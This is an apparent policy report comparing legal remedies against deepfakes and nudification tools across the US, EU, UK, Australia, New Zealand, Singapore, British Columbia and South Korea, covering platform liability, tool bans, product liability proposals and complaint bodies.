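In the United States, calling a right "intellectual property" can decide whether a victim may sue a platform. Section 230, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend allegedly created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than 1,000 men came to his home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick complained to Grindr repeatedly and then sued it. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, mainly because of Section 230. The woman in the fourth case would face the same problem if she sued an American platform that ignored her reports.

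Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that exception includes state rights of publicity. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held in 2007 that it covers only federal rights. Another appeals court disagreed in 2021 and let Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The exception does not cover ordinary privacy claims in either region, so a private person whose dignity was injured has no claim against a platform, even where a presenter whose face helps sell things may have one.

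Tennessee and Congress have both built on publicity rights. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's voice, including simulations of it. People can sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation, even outside advertising. That would cover a stranger who uses a woman's likeness in a fake profile, and a court could order him to stop. She would still get little money if the court looked only at her financial loss and his profit.

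The NO FAKES bill would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). It would require platforms to remove fakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The 2025 version explicitly treated the right as intellectual property for purposes of Section 230, so victims could sue platforms that did not comply.

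| | Denmark's plan | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | US NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| How a victim gets a fake removed | Reports it to the platform as illegal content | Asks a court for an order | Notifies the platform |
| Protection after death | 50 years | 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues | Up to 70 years in the 2025 version |
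| Position in early December 2026 | Before parliament | In force | Approved by a Senate committee; no vote by the full Senate was public |

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. Some senators had raised concerns about free speech, which they expected to resolve before the full Senate votes, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Shortly before the committee vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms would be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for fakes as well as respond to complaints. Platforms may remove lawful parodies to avoid that liability. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

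### Deepfakes of the dead

The GDPR does not apply to information about dead people, but EU countries may make their own rules. Denmark's data protection law applies for ten years after a person's death. British data protection law covers only the living. In England and the United States, relatives generally cannot sue for defamation of someone who has died.

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a "cameo" feature meant to let living people control who used their likeness. Barrington criticises the feature for weak safeguards against impersonation. OpenAI did not extend this control to historical figures, and users were soon making videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of them racist. Within days of the release, Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams.

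On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of King at the request of his estate. It said that representatives of other public figures who had recently died could also ask it not to use those figures' likenesses. This was company policy, and no court ordered it. King's estate was in a strong position because Georgia's highest court had ruled in 1982 that his right of publicity survived his death. Williams' father had left the rights in his likeness to a charitable foundation, so a child who receives such videos may not be the person with a right to object.

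California protects a dead person's identity for 70 years, but only if it had commercial value when the person died or because of the death. New York has similar limits, with extra rules for performers. If someone makes a deepfake of a dead bus driver whose identity had no commercial value and sends it to his daughter, she has no claim under those laws. In Germany, the spouse and children can object to the circulation of a dead person's picture for ten years. China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over the use of the person's likeness, with no fixed time limit.

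Giving relatives broader rights over a dead person's face and voice raises the question of whose consent should count. One child may want an AI video of a dead parent to play at a memorial, while another finds it grotesque. Heirs who can license these rights could also approve a performance that the dead person would have refused. A long period of protection could get in the way of documentaries and historical drama, so any such right needs exceptions like those for satire. A rule limited to deceptive or degrading fakes would avoid many of these problems, but it would not help a relative who objects to any imitation.

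### Finding the maker and making him pay

In the United States, a victim who does not know who made a fake can sue "John Doe". She asks the court to make the platform hand over the account's email and IP addresses, then asks the internet provider who was using those IP addresses. Many American courts first require her to notify the account holder and produce evidence for her claim, because they protect anonymous speakers. English courts can order similar disclosure, but the applicant normally pays the platform's costs. The search may lead only to a false email address or a service that hides the user's location.

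Hugenholtz cites a 2022 study for the Dutch justice ministry, which found that existing law was enough to prohibit deepfakes and that the real problem was enforcement. That is a good argument against relying on a new right to sue, but a weaker one against the removal part of the Danish plan, which would work even if nobody identified the maker.

A claimant who wins may not be paid. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had spread real intimate pictures of her, and her lawyer acknowledged that she was unlikely to collect most of it. Lawyers who work for a share of the award look for defendants with money, but the person behind a private deepfake may be a pupil or an unemployed former partner. The defendant's home insurance usually does not cover deliberate harm. In England, a claimant who loses may also have to pay much of the other side's legal costs.

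A lawsuit can also draw attention to the fake. Some courts let victims of sexual abuse sue under a pseudonym, but a teacher who sues over a fake racist video may have to repeat the allegation in public. Some places have made civil claims easier, for example through tribunals with simplified procedures.

Of the four invented cases, the colleague whose picture was sent to a closed group chat may have the best lawsuit in practice, if her country's law covers non-commercial use. She knows who made the picture, one of his friends can give evidence, and he could pay her from his salary.

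## Rules for the tools that make the images

Even when a victim cannot find the person who made a fake, or finds a 14-year-old with no money, they may be able to identify the company whose software produced it. One supplier can serve thousands of abusers, usually for money, and can change its software to refuse their requests. Acting against the supplier can also prevent a fake from being made, whereas most of the laws described so far apply only once it exists. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch gave a similar reason for supporting an EU ban on nudification tools, arguing that existing laws such as the DSA mainly deal with how the images spread on platforms.

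### Three ways of supplying a tool

How much control a supplier has depends on how people get the tool.

A nudification site or app runs on its operator's servers, so the operator receives every photograph and can refuse any of them or shut the service down.

A general chatbot such as Grok also runs on a company's servers, but most of its users use it for things other than making these images. Lawmakers have to decide how much misuse the company must prevent.

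Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't control it. Several people may share responsibility for such a model, because often one person releases a general model, another adapts it to make nudes, and a third hosts the adapted version.

### The EU's labelling duty and the private user

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and deployers use one. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Obvious satire and art need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

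A pupil who fakes a video of a teacher does not have to label it, because the labelling duty applies to deployers. A person who uses AI for a "personal non-professional activity" is not a deployer, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*. A political party or newspaper that published the same video would have to label it. A label would do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the humiliation does not depend on viewers believing the image is real.

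Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on what their systems produce. Because this duty falls on the company, it applies even if the user is a private person. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A teacher accused over a fake video could ask the school to check it for a mark, which would help to clear the teacher if found. The lack of a mark would prove nothing, since people can remove marks or use a model that doesn't add them.

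### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the AI Act did not ban nudification tools. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final ban is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

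Article 5 of the AI Act now prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of systems that make or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent. That consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A separate clause bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

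A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

1. Making such material is the intended purpose of the system.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second situation brings general chatbots within the ban. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so they don't have to be perfect. A tool intended for nude images needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A checkbox where the user claims to have permission would be hard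 to defend as reliable.

The ban's list of intimate parts is shorter than the English one. It covers genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, but not partial nudity that leaves these hidden. The ban therefore does not cover a tool that only puts a colleague in a bikini, and it would not have covered many of the Grok images. But the ban is unusually wide in one way, because it includes sound. A clone of a woman's voice in a fake sexual recording could qualify without any picture.

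The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system to make such material. A man who uses a site to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph for his own amusement is apparently not a deployer, so he does not break the rule, although the site does. An authority might reply that the Act elsewhere limits the exclusion of personal users to "purely personal" activity, and that a crime against someone else is not purely personal. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The guidelines would be a good place to settle the point.

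Hobbyists who share tools may also fall outside the rules. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system counts as reaching the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. A free site funded by advertising meets this test, but a volunteer who uploads an adapted model and earns nothing may not. The rules also cover systems "put into service", but that requires the supplier to provide the system to a deployer or use it himself, and private downloaders are not deployers.

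### Who enforces the ban

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over systems whose model and application come from the same company or group, and over systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions, and standalone Grok fits the first. The AI Office therefore does not need to show that the standalone app is a "related system" of X, a difficulty the Commission faces under the DSA. For Grok on X, the DSA's risk assessments remain the starting point.

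Most nudification sites run models that somebody else developed, so national authorities are responsible for them. According to the preamble, member states have been slow to set up these authorities. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also inspect offices, order changes and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys. The money goes to the EU budget.

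On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The ban had begun only one day before the count, and no authority could have finished a case by then, so the figure is a baseline for judging later enforcement.

### The British offence of making or supplying a generator

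Parliament chose a criminal offence instead of a regulator's rule. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything for generating purported intimate images, including a program, file or online service. The term "purported intimate image" has the same meaning as in the creation offence, so it covers some pictures of people in their underwear. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for making a fake. An offender sentenced to a year or more also goes on the sex offenders register.

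The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use, so prosecutors do not have to prove what he intended. He has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not consented. Further defences cover investigating crime and work by the security services and Ofcom.

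The offence covers companies, and directors or managers who consent to the crime or connive at it are also guilty. It applies to British people and British companies acting abroad. Internet providers that only carry data are exempt. A company that hosts a user's file is exempt until it knows that the file is a generator, and must then remove it promptly.

Owning a generator is not an offence, although Osborne Clarke's summary groups possession with the other acts. Possession is part of a parallel offence on tools for making child sexual abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. One argument for extending this to tools for making images of adults is that police who seize a laptop may find the software but none of the pictures. But many people own general models that could make a nude, and a careless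 definition would make them suspects. A possession offence limited to tools made or adapted for the purpose, like the one on child abuse images, would avoid most of that problem.

### Does either law cover a general-purpose model?

Almost any capable image model can be made to produce a nude, and so can ordinary photo-editing software. Few people would say that either exists for that purpose, so a developer probably doesn't commit the English offence by releasing a general model. But if a company advertises a "spicy" mode, or keeps selling its generator unchanged after learning that customers use it to undress strangers, prosecutors could argue that a reasonable person would now think the generator was made for that purpose. The company would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, a demanding standard. No court had interpreted the test in its first months.

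The EU ban addresses the question directly, because it depends on what the company should have foreseen and what safeguards it built. It is therefore the stronger law against a negligent chatbot company, while the English offence is stronger against individuals because it requires neither a business nor a customer.

| Person or company | EU ban | Offence in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a nudification site | Covered | Covered |
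| Runs a general chatbot with weak safeguards | Covered if fake nudes are foreseeable and reproducible | Only if a reasonable person would consider that it supplies the chatbot for that use |
| Adapts a model to make fake nudes and gives it away | Doubtful if there is no commercial activity | Covered |
| Adapts a model to make fake nudes, for himself alone | Doubtful | Covered |
| Downloads a ready-made model and runs it at home | Apparently not covered | Not covered, though making the image is a separate crime |

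### Suits and warnings against suppliers

Public authorities were already pursuing tool sellers under older laws. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. He used California's unfair competition law, which lets officials sue over business practices that break other laws. He therefore did not need to show that the sites had deceived their customers, a requirement that is a problem for consumer agencies elsewhere.

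By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. One operator, Briver, had settled for $100,000 and accepted a court order against running such sites. This was a good result for a local office suing companies in several countries. But a site that blocks Californians still works in other states, and people there can use it to make images of women who live anywhere.

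Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, warned a British company in September 2025 that its nudification sites were breaking an industry standard meant to prevent child sexual exploitation material. About 100,000 Australians a month were visiting the sites, and the company faced a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In November the company withdrew the sites from Australia, though they stayed open to people in other countries. The regulator needed only about two months, mainly because it could identify the company and had a rule that applied to the service itself.

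Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudification apps, in June 2025. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher at Cornell Tech, had counted more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year, and Meta earned money from the advertisements before it sued. Meta accused the company of repeatedly evading its advertising checks and asked a Hong Kong court to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. No judgment is publicly known. A complete victory would cut off a supply of new customers but leave the apps working, because the claim concerns only the advertising.

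Other operators are harder to reach. In October 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company behind ClothOff, a popular nudification site, to stop processing Italian users' data. That month a New Jersey teenager sued the same company, alleging that a classmate had used ClothOff on a photograph of her taken when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe its operators are in Belarus.

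### Treating AI developers as manufacturers

A car maker that leaves out a cheap safety device may have to pay the people its cars injure, including pedestrians who never bought one. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) propose that American courts apply the same rule to AI developers. They consider suits against users futile, because most abusers are anonymous or have no money, and suits against platforms blocked by Section 230. Victims can identify developers, who can pay and can fix the product. Legislatures would not need to act, because judges developed product liability law and can extend it.

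The claim would be for a design defect, which in many states means that the product lacked a safety measure worth its cost. Under the proposal, a tool would be defective if it lets people make sexual deepfakes of real people instantly, anonymously and untraceably. The proposal includes two safeguards. The developer could make each sexual image traceable to the user who created it, for example through registered accounts and hidden marks. It could also stop users from basing sexual images on uploaded photographs, so that they could only describe them in words. Users making nonsexual images could remain anonymous.

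The ban on uploads would protect private people better than famous ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, because a model may have learned a film star's face from its training data but cannot draw a colleague whose photos were not in that data. A developer with adequate safeguards would not be liable for a fake that someone made despite them.

Defendants could deny that software is a product, since the leading American summary of the law defines a product as tangible property. But a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product in 2025, and the EU's new product liability directive expressly includes software. Defendants could also argue that the user, not the company, chose to make the picture. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the company's role to leaving a loaded gun in a playground, where the person who left it is responsible even though a child pulls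 the trigger.

The playground comparison works well for a nudification site. It is weaker for a general image generator, which has many good uses where the company leaves it. The proposal partly meets this objection because its safeguards apply only to sexual images. The harder obstacle is that American courts usually compensate emotional harm in product cases only if there is also a physical injury. The proposal argues that courts adopted this limit to avoid an endless line of claimants, and that here only the person in the picture could sue. That is a good reason for judges to change the rule, but a victim would have to find a court willing to do it.

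They develop the claim for sexual deepfakes and doubt that it would work for political ones, where the main injury is to the public. The teacher in the fake racist video falls between the two. The teacher is as identifiable as the woman in a fake nude and may lose a job, so the argument about foreseeable victims could extend to this case. The two safeguards would not cover it, except that a traceable video would lead back to the pupil.

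The proposal is weakest on open models, because other people can remove a model's safeguards once the developer has published it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest holding those people liable instead, or accepting that a developer has done enough if its licence forbids removing the safeguards. A licence will not deter someone who plans to make fake nude images of his classmates. The paper's argument that any technical hurdle discourages casual abusers is more persuasive, although the hurdle disappears when somebody packages the altered model into an app where users only have to upload a photo.

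### A model on the abuser's own computer

Suppose the man in the first invented case makes the fake of his colleague with a downloaded model on his own computer. Privacy regulators then have no company to hold responsible, no service carries the image, and the EU ban probably does not cover him because his use is personal.

The law can still apply to the people who supplied the model. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems, but not from the bans in Article 5. When Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, users could switch off the nudity filter by changing a line or two of code. A developer who released a model with such a filter today would struggle to call it an adequate safeguard, because users can switch it off without significantly modifying the model. Removing nudity from the training data works better, since the model then never learns to generate it.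 Stability AI tried this in a later version, but some users complained and trained the ability back in.

A developer could also argue that the ban doesn't cover a bare model, because it applies to "AI systems" and, under the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds parts such as a user interface. If placing on the market means the first supply, a developer could also argue that it supplied an older model years before the ban. Neither argument helps a company that sells a finished app, but both could protect the original source of the file on the man's computer.

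The websites that host adapted models may be a better target. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Within weeks, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to another host, Hugging Face. Later that year, after a warning from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce the risk that the models will be used to make child abuse material. Under the English offence, a host that learns it is storing a generator must remove it promptly or risk prosecution. These measures don't affect copies that people have already saved.

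In England, the man may have committed two crimes. He commits the creation offence by making the picture, which carries a maximum of six months in prison. If he first trained the model on photographs of his colleague to produce fake nudes of her, he has probably also committed the offence of adapting a generator, which carries a maximum of three years. Someone who downloads a finished model and makes the same picture faces only the creation charge. In a country that punishes neither making the image nor adapting the tool, the man breaks no specific rule unless he shares the picture.

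## Public bodies that take individual victims' complaints

Rules on tools may prevent future fakes, but a woman whose fake nude is already circulating needs someone to deal with that picture. Ofcom does not rule on individual posts, and the police need an offence and a suspect. Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, British Columbia and South Korea each have a body that takes complaints by one person against another. The complainant does not have to show that the other person was in business, and the body can act without a criminal conviction.

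### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

The eSafety Commissioner supervises companies, as Ofcom does, but also handles individual complaints. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, a complaint about an intimate image can go through five steps:

1. The person shown, or someone she authorises, reports the image online for free. Either she or the person who posted it must ordinarily live in Australia.
2. Staff check that the image appears to show her in an intimate state and that she did not consent. Altered images count, and so do pictures that reach only one other person through a messaging service.
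3. Staff often start by asking the platform informally to take the picture down.
4. If that fails, the commissioner can send a removal notice to the person who posted it, the platform or the company hosting the site. The recipient normally has 24 hours to comply.
5. If the recipient ignores the notice, the commissioner can issue a fine or ask the Federal Court for a civil penalty. The court needs only to find the breach more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial.

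Someone who objects to a notice can ask the regulator to reconsider and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can cancel it.

The commissioner also handles complaints about bullying of children and serious online abuse of adults, whether or not the material involves nudity. Material qualifies as adult abuse only if a reasonable person would conclude that it was probably intended to cause serious physical or mental harm, and it must also be menacing, harassing or offensive. Damage to someone's reputation is not enough. Under the 2021 Act, complainants in both schemes had to report the material to the platform first and give it 48 hours to respond.

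The commissioner's best-known case is against Anthony Rotondo, who posted deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepFakes.com, which has since shut down. He posted 12 pornographic fakes of six women between late 2022 and October 2023, according to Information Age's *Australian man fined $350k for making AI deepfakes*. Rotondo refused to obey a removal notice, saying it meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. The commissioner sued him in October 2023. He then disobeyed court orders, and the Federal Court of Australia punished him for contempt, fining him A$10,000 on one of the charges.

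In September 2025 the court ordered him to pay a penalty of A$343,500 plus costs, according to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*. The penalty, which works out to A$28,625 per image, goes to the government, not to the women. The scheme covers posting an image or threatening to post it, but not making one, although the Information Age headline says he was fined for making deepfakes.

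McGlynn (2025), in *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, writes that the judge relied on her evidence in finding that civil penalties can deter other people. One case cannot show whether penalties have this effect. Rotondo was also easier to pursue than most abusers, because the commissioner knew his name and an Australian court could reach him.

Parliament extended the commissioner's powers in November 2026. Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that companies must now act proactively against harmful content or face fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Other parts of the law took effect within weeks. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the commissioner can now order the removal or blocking of apps and websites mainly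 designed or used to make fake nudes, and that platforms face higher penalties for ignoring removal notices.

### New Zealand's Netsafe and the District Court

Under New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015, complaints go first to Netsafe, a non-profit that the government appointed to assess them. Netsafe can advise the victim, negotiate with the person who posted the material and contact the platform, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. If the complaint is still unresolved after Netsafe has had a reasonable chance to deal with it, the victim can apply, without paying a fee, to the District Court for an order. Parents can apply on behalf of their children.

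The Act covers text, pictures and recordings sent by any electronic means, including private messages. Several of its ten principles fit non-sexual fakes. Under these, a message should not make a false allegation, harass someone, disclose sensitive personal facts or be grossly offensive to a reasonable person in the victim's position. A judge can make an order if someone has breached a principle seriously or repeatedly, or threatens a serious breach, and the breach has caused or is likely to cause serious emotional distress.

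The judge can order the person responsible to take the material down, stop the conduct, publish a correction or apologise. The judge can also order a platform to take material down or to tell the court who runs an anonymous account. The judge considers factors such as the purpose of the message, whether it was true and whether it concerned a matter of public interest. Disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison or a fine of up to NZ$5,000 for an individual, and a fine of up to NZ$20,000 for a company. Either side can appeal to the High Court.

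The Act also gives platforms an incentive to respond to complaints without a court order. A platform can protect itself from liability by forwarding a complaint to the author within 48 hours of receiving it. The author then has 48 hours to object. If the author does not reply, or the platform cannot contact them, the platform must remove the material to keep its protection. If the author objects, the material stays up until a court decides. Unlike the US Take It Down Act, this process lets the author object, but it can take four days.

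### Singapore's Online Safety Commission

Singapore's parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act in November 2025, and the Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026. The Connected to India article *Singapore moves to tighten online safety laws* links the plan to a finding by Singapore's media regulator that social media companies had not acted promptly on more than half of legitimate complaints.

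The Act lists 13 harms, but the commission started with five: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), harassment, and stalking. The other eight include online impersonation and "inauthentic material abuse", which covers realistic fakes that are not sexual. These two categories would help most with the fakes that other countries' laws miss. The Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026) gives no dates for the other eight, which will start "progressively".

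Victims generally report the content to the platform first, but can take the most serious cases, such as those involving intimate images, straight to the commission. The commissioner can then direct the person who posted the content, the administrator of the group or page, or the platform to remove it, and can have the abuser's account restricted. Anyone who disobeys commits an offence and can face a fine or, for an individual, prison. The commissioner can also have internet providers block a service that does not comply. A person who objects to a direction can ask the commissioner to reconsider and then go to an appeal panel.

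The power over group administrators matters for private sharing because an administrator can delete a picture or remove a member even if the platform cannot read the chat. The commissioner can also require a platform to hand over what it knows about an anonymous user's identity. A victim can ask for that information for specified purposes, such as suing, and must accept conditions meant to prevent its misuse.

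The Act also created new civil claims. Victims of the first five harms can sue the person who posted the content, or an administrator or platform that failed to take reasonable steps after receiving notice. A court can award damages and order the defendant to stop.

### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has heard claims since 29 January 2024 about intimate images that someone shared, or threatened to share, without the consent of the person shown. The online tribunal also settles small debts and disputes between apartment owners. Its public guide, *Intimate Images*, says these images include deepfakes and images in which a person looks "nude or nearly nude". That wording might cover some of the underwear and bikini images that the US federal offence leaves out.

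The applicant fills in an online form and submits the image, if she has it, or other evidence such as screenshots and witness statements. A case manager helps her prepare, and a tribunal member then decides. She does not need a lawyer or need to know who shared the image, and she pays no fee for a removal order. Anyone aged 14 or over can apply for an order on their own. The tribunal must ban publication of her name unless she is an adult who asks it not to and the tribunal member agrees.

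The tribunal can order people, websites and search engines to delete the picture or stop listing it. An individual who disobeys may have to pay the government up to C$500 a day, to a maximum of C$10,000 per penalty order. For companies, the limits are C$5,000 a day and C$100,000. The applicant can also claim damages, and the maximum rose from C$5,000 to C$75,000 in March 2026, according to the B.C. government (2026). Anyone who disagrees with a decision can ask the province's Supreme Court to review it.

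The higher limit is already leading to larger awards. Lee's *Sharing Someone's Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* (2026) describes an award of C$50,000 against a man who had sent a former partner's photographs to users of an internet forum. *'Living in fear'* (Daily Hive, 2026) reports that he admitted sharing them but said he had not intended anyone to post them online. The tribunal still held him responsible. One post had more than 30,000 views. *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in December the tribunal awarded the full C$75,000 against a man who shared a woman's images and demanded money to remove them. As with any lawsuit, the victim still has to collect the money.

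The process is weakest after the decision, because the applicant, not the tribunal, has to send the removal order to anyone who took no part in the case and check whether people obey it. A provincial support service can help. If the applicant does not know who has the picture, she may only be able to send the order to the platforms.

In March 2025, a woman whom the Civil Resolution Tribunal calls TR obtained an order requiring X to delete an intimate image of her. X blocked the image in Canada but did not delete it, and at least one account kept reposting it. TR had to find and report each new post before X blocked it. She had no lawyer, and some of the arguments she filed came from an AI tool that had invented a quotation from a real case, but she won. In *Re X Corp* (2025), vice-chair Eric Regehr imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000, the tribunal's first against an internet company.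 He pointed out that most of the world could still see the image and Canadians could get around the block.

X asked a court to review the penalty, and TR applied for a second one. This time X brought much more evidence, including an expert's opinion that the picture would be legal in the United States and that American courts had refused to enforce similar Canadian orders. Steacy (2026), in *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*, reports that Regehr refused the second penalty on 2 November 2026. He found that X had not obeyed the strict terms of the order but had made every reasonable effort by blocking the image. He also refused to make TR pay X's legal fees of about US$119,000. The Canadian Press' report on the November ruling (2026) says Regehr reversed the first penalty, but Steacy mentions only the refusal of the second and notes that no court ruling on the first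 had been published.

### South Korea's support centre and content regulator

In South Korea, public employees do much of the work that victims in British Columbia do themselves. The Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center, which a public institute has run since 2018, searches for copies of a sexual image, asks websites to delete them, and keeps checking for new ones. It also offers counselling and helps victims find lawyers and doctors. The service is free to victims, and the state can try to recover the cost of deletion from the offender.

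The centre cannot force a website to comply, so it refers unresolved cases to the state's content regulator, which the government reorganised in 2025. The regulator reviews sexual images by electronic vote, usually within about a day. Formally, it can only ask a Korean service to delete a picture or ask internet providers to block a foreign page, but Korean companies nearly always comply. A person who objects can appeal to the regulator and then go to court.

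The regulator also takes complaints about defamation and portrait rights violations, so it can deal with fakes that are not sexual. Those complaints are harder to judge and do not get the same fast treatment.

### What the case figures count

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal received 222 new intimate image claims in the year to March 2025, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). It closed 148, including 102 by final decision and 43 by withdrawal or agreement. Half took 42 days or less, and the average was 58 days. That is much faster than the tribunal's other disputes, which took between 248 and 378 days on average, but much slower than a 24-hour removal notice.

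Intimate image claims fell from about 33 a month to about 18. The report describes them as up 326%, but the previous year's total of 68 covered only the first two months of the scheme. The provincial government counted 486 submissions between January 2024 and March 2026, which implies about 16 a month in the year to March 2026. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had resolved 389 of them. It received 33 in one month in mid-2026, after the limit on damages rose.

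A "resolved" claim is not necessarily one the victim won. In that month, the Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 32 claims for removal orders, 14 of them because the applicant withdrew. An applicant may withdraw because the image has been taken down or because she has given up. The annual figures do not show how many decisions went in the applicant's favour, how many images were deepfakes or how many were taken down. Most decisions are unpublished, and the tribunal's satisfaction survey for that year left out people with intimate image claims.

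Australia's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told a Senate inquiry in 2024 that her office succeeded in removing intimate images in about 98% of cases. That rate can cover only images that someone found and reported, not copies on people's phones or in chats the victim never learned about. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026) reports that the office received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion alone in the second half of 2025, roughly ten times what British Columbia's tribunal received in a full year for all kinds of intimate image abuse. Australia has about five times as many people as British Columbia, so population explains only part of the difference.

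South Korea's centre reported helping 10,305 people in 2024, including 1,384 victims of fake or edited images, up from 423 in 2023. It helped with deletion about 300,000 times, an average of about 29 times per person, which suggests that pictures spread widely and that a single removal order might achieve little. The deletion figure measures the centre's work rather than the number of pictures removed. The police figure of 28,356 victims for the later crackdown probably counts some people more than once.

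Singapore's commission had been open for only five months by early December, which is too short a time to judge it. A test that found platforms handled complaints badly led to its creation, and the result would be a good baseline if the regulator repeats the test.

### The four cases before a complaints body

| Body | Fake kept on a phone | Fake nude in a closed chat | Racist video of a teacher | Fake profile with a cloned voice |
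|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner | No | Yes | Only if probably meant to cause serious harm | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Netsafe and the District Court | No | Yes | Yes, as a false allegation | Perhaps, if it breaches one of the ten principles |
| Singapore's commission | No | Yes | Perhaps as harassment now; more clearly once the rule on inauthentic material starts | Not until the rule on impersonation starts |
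| British Columbia's tribunal | No | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea's centre and regulator | No | Yes, but they may be unable to see the chat | The regulator, as defamation | The regulator, perhaps, for use of her face |

None of these bodies can order a man to delete a sexual deepfake of a colleague while he keeps it to himself. The British Columbia tribunal tells applicants that it cannot help if someone has a copy but has not shared it or threatened to. If he threatens to share it, the Australian and Canadian bodies can act before anyone else sees it, and New Zealand's judges can if the threatened breach is serious.

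Once the man sends the picture to a closed group, these bodies are more useful to the colleague than any regulator focused on companies, because they can order him to delete it. A friend in the group can supply a screenshot. In Singapore, the commission can also issue directions to whoever runs the group. An order cannot guarantee that every member deletes their copy, and the colleague may not know who the other members are.

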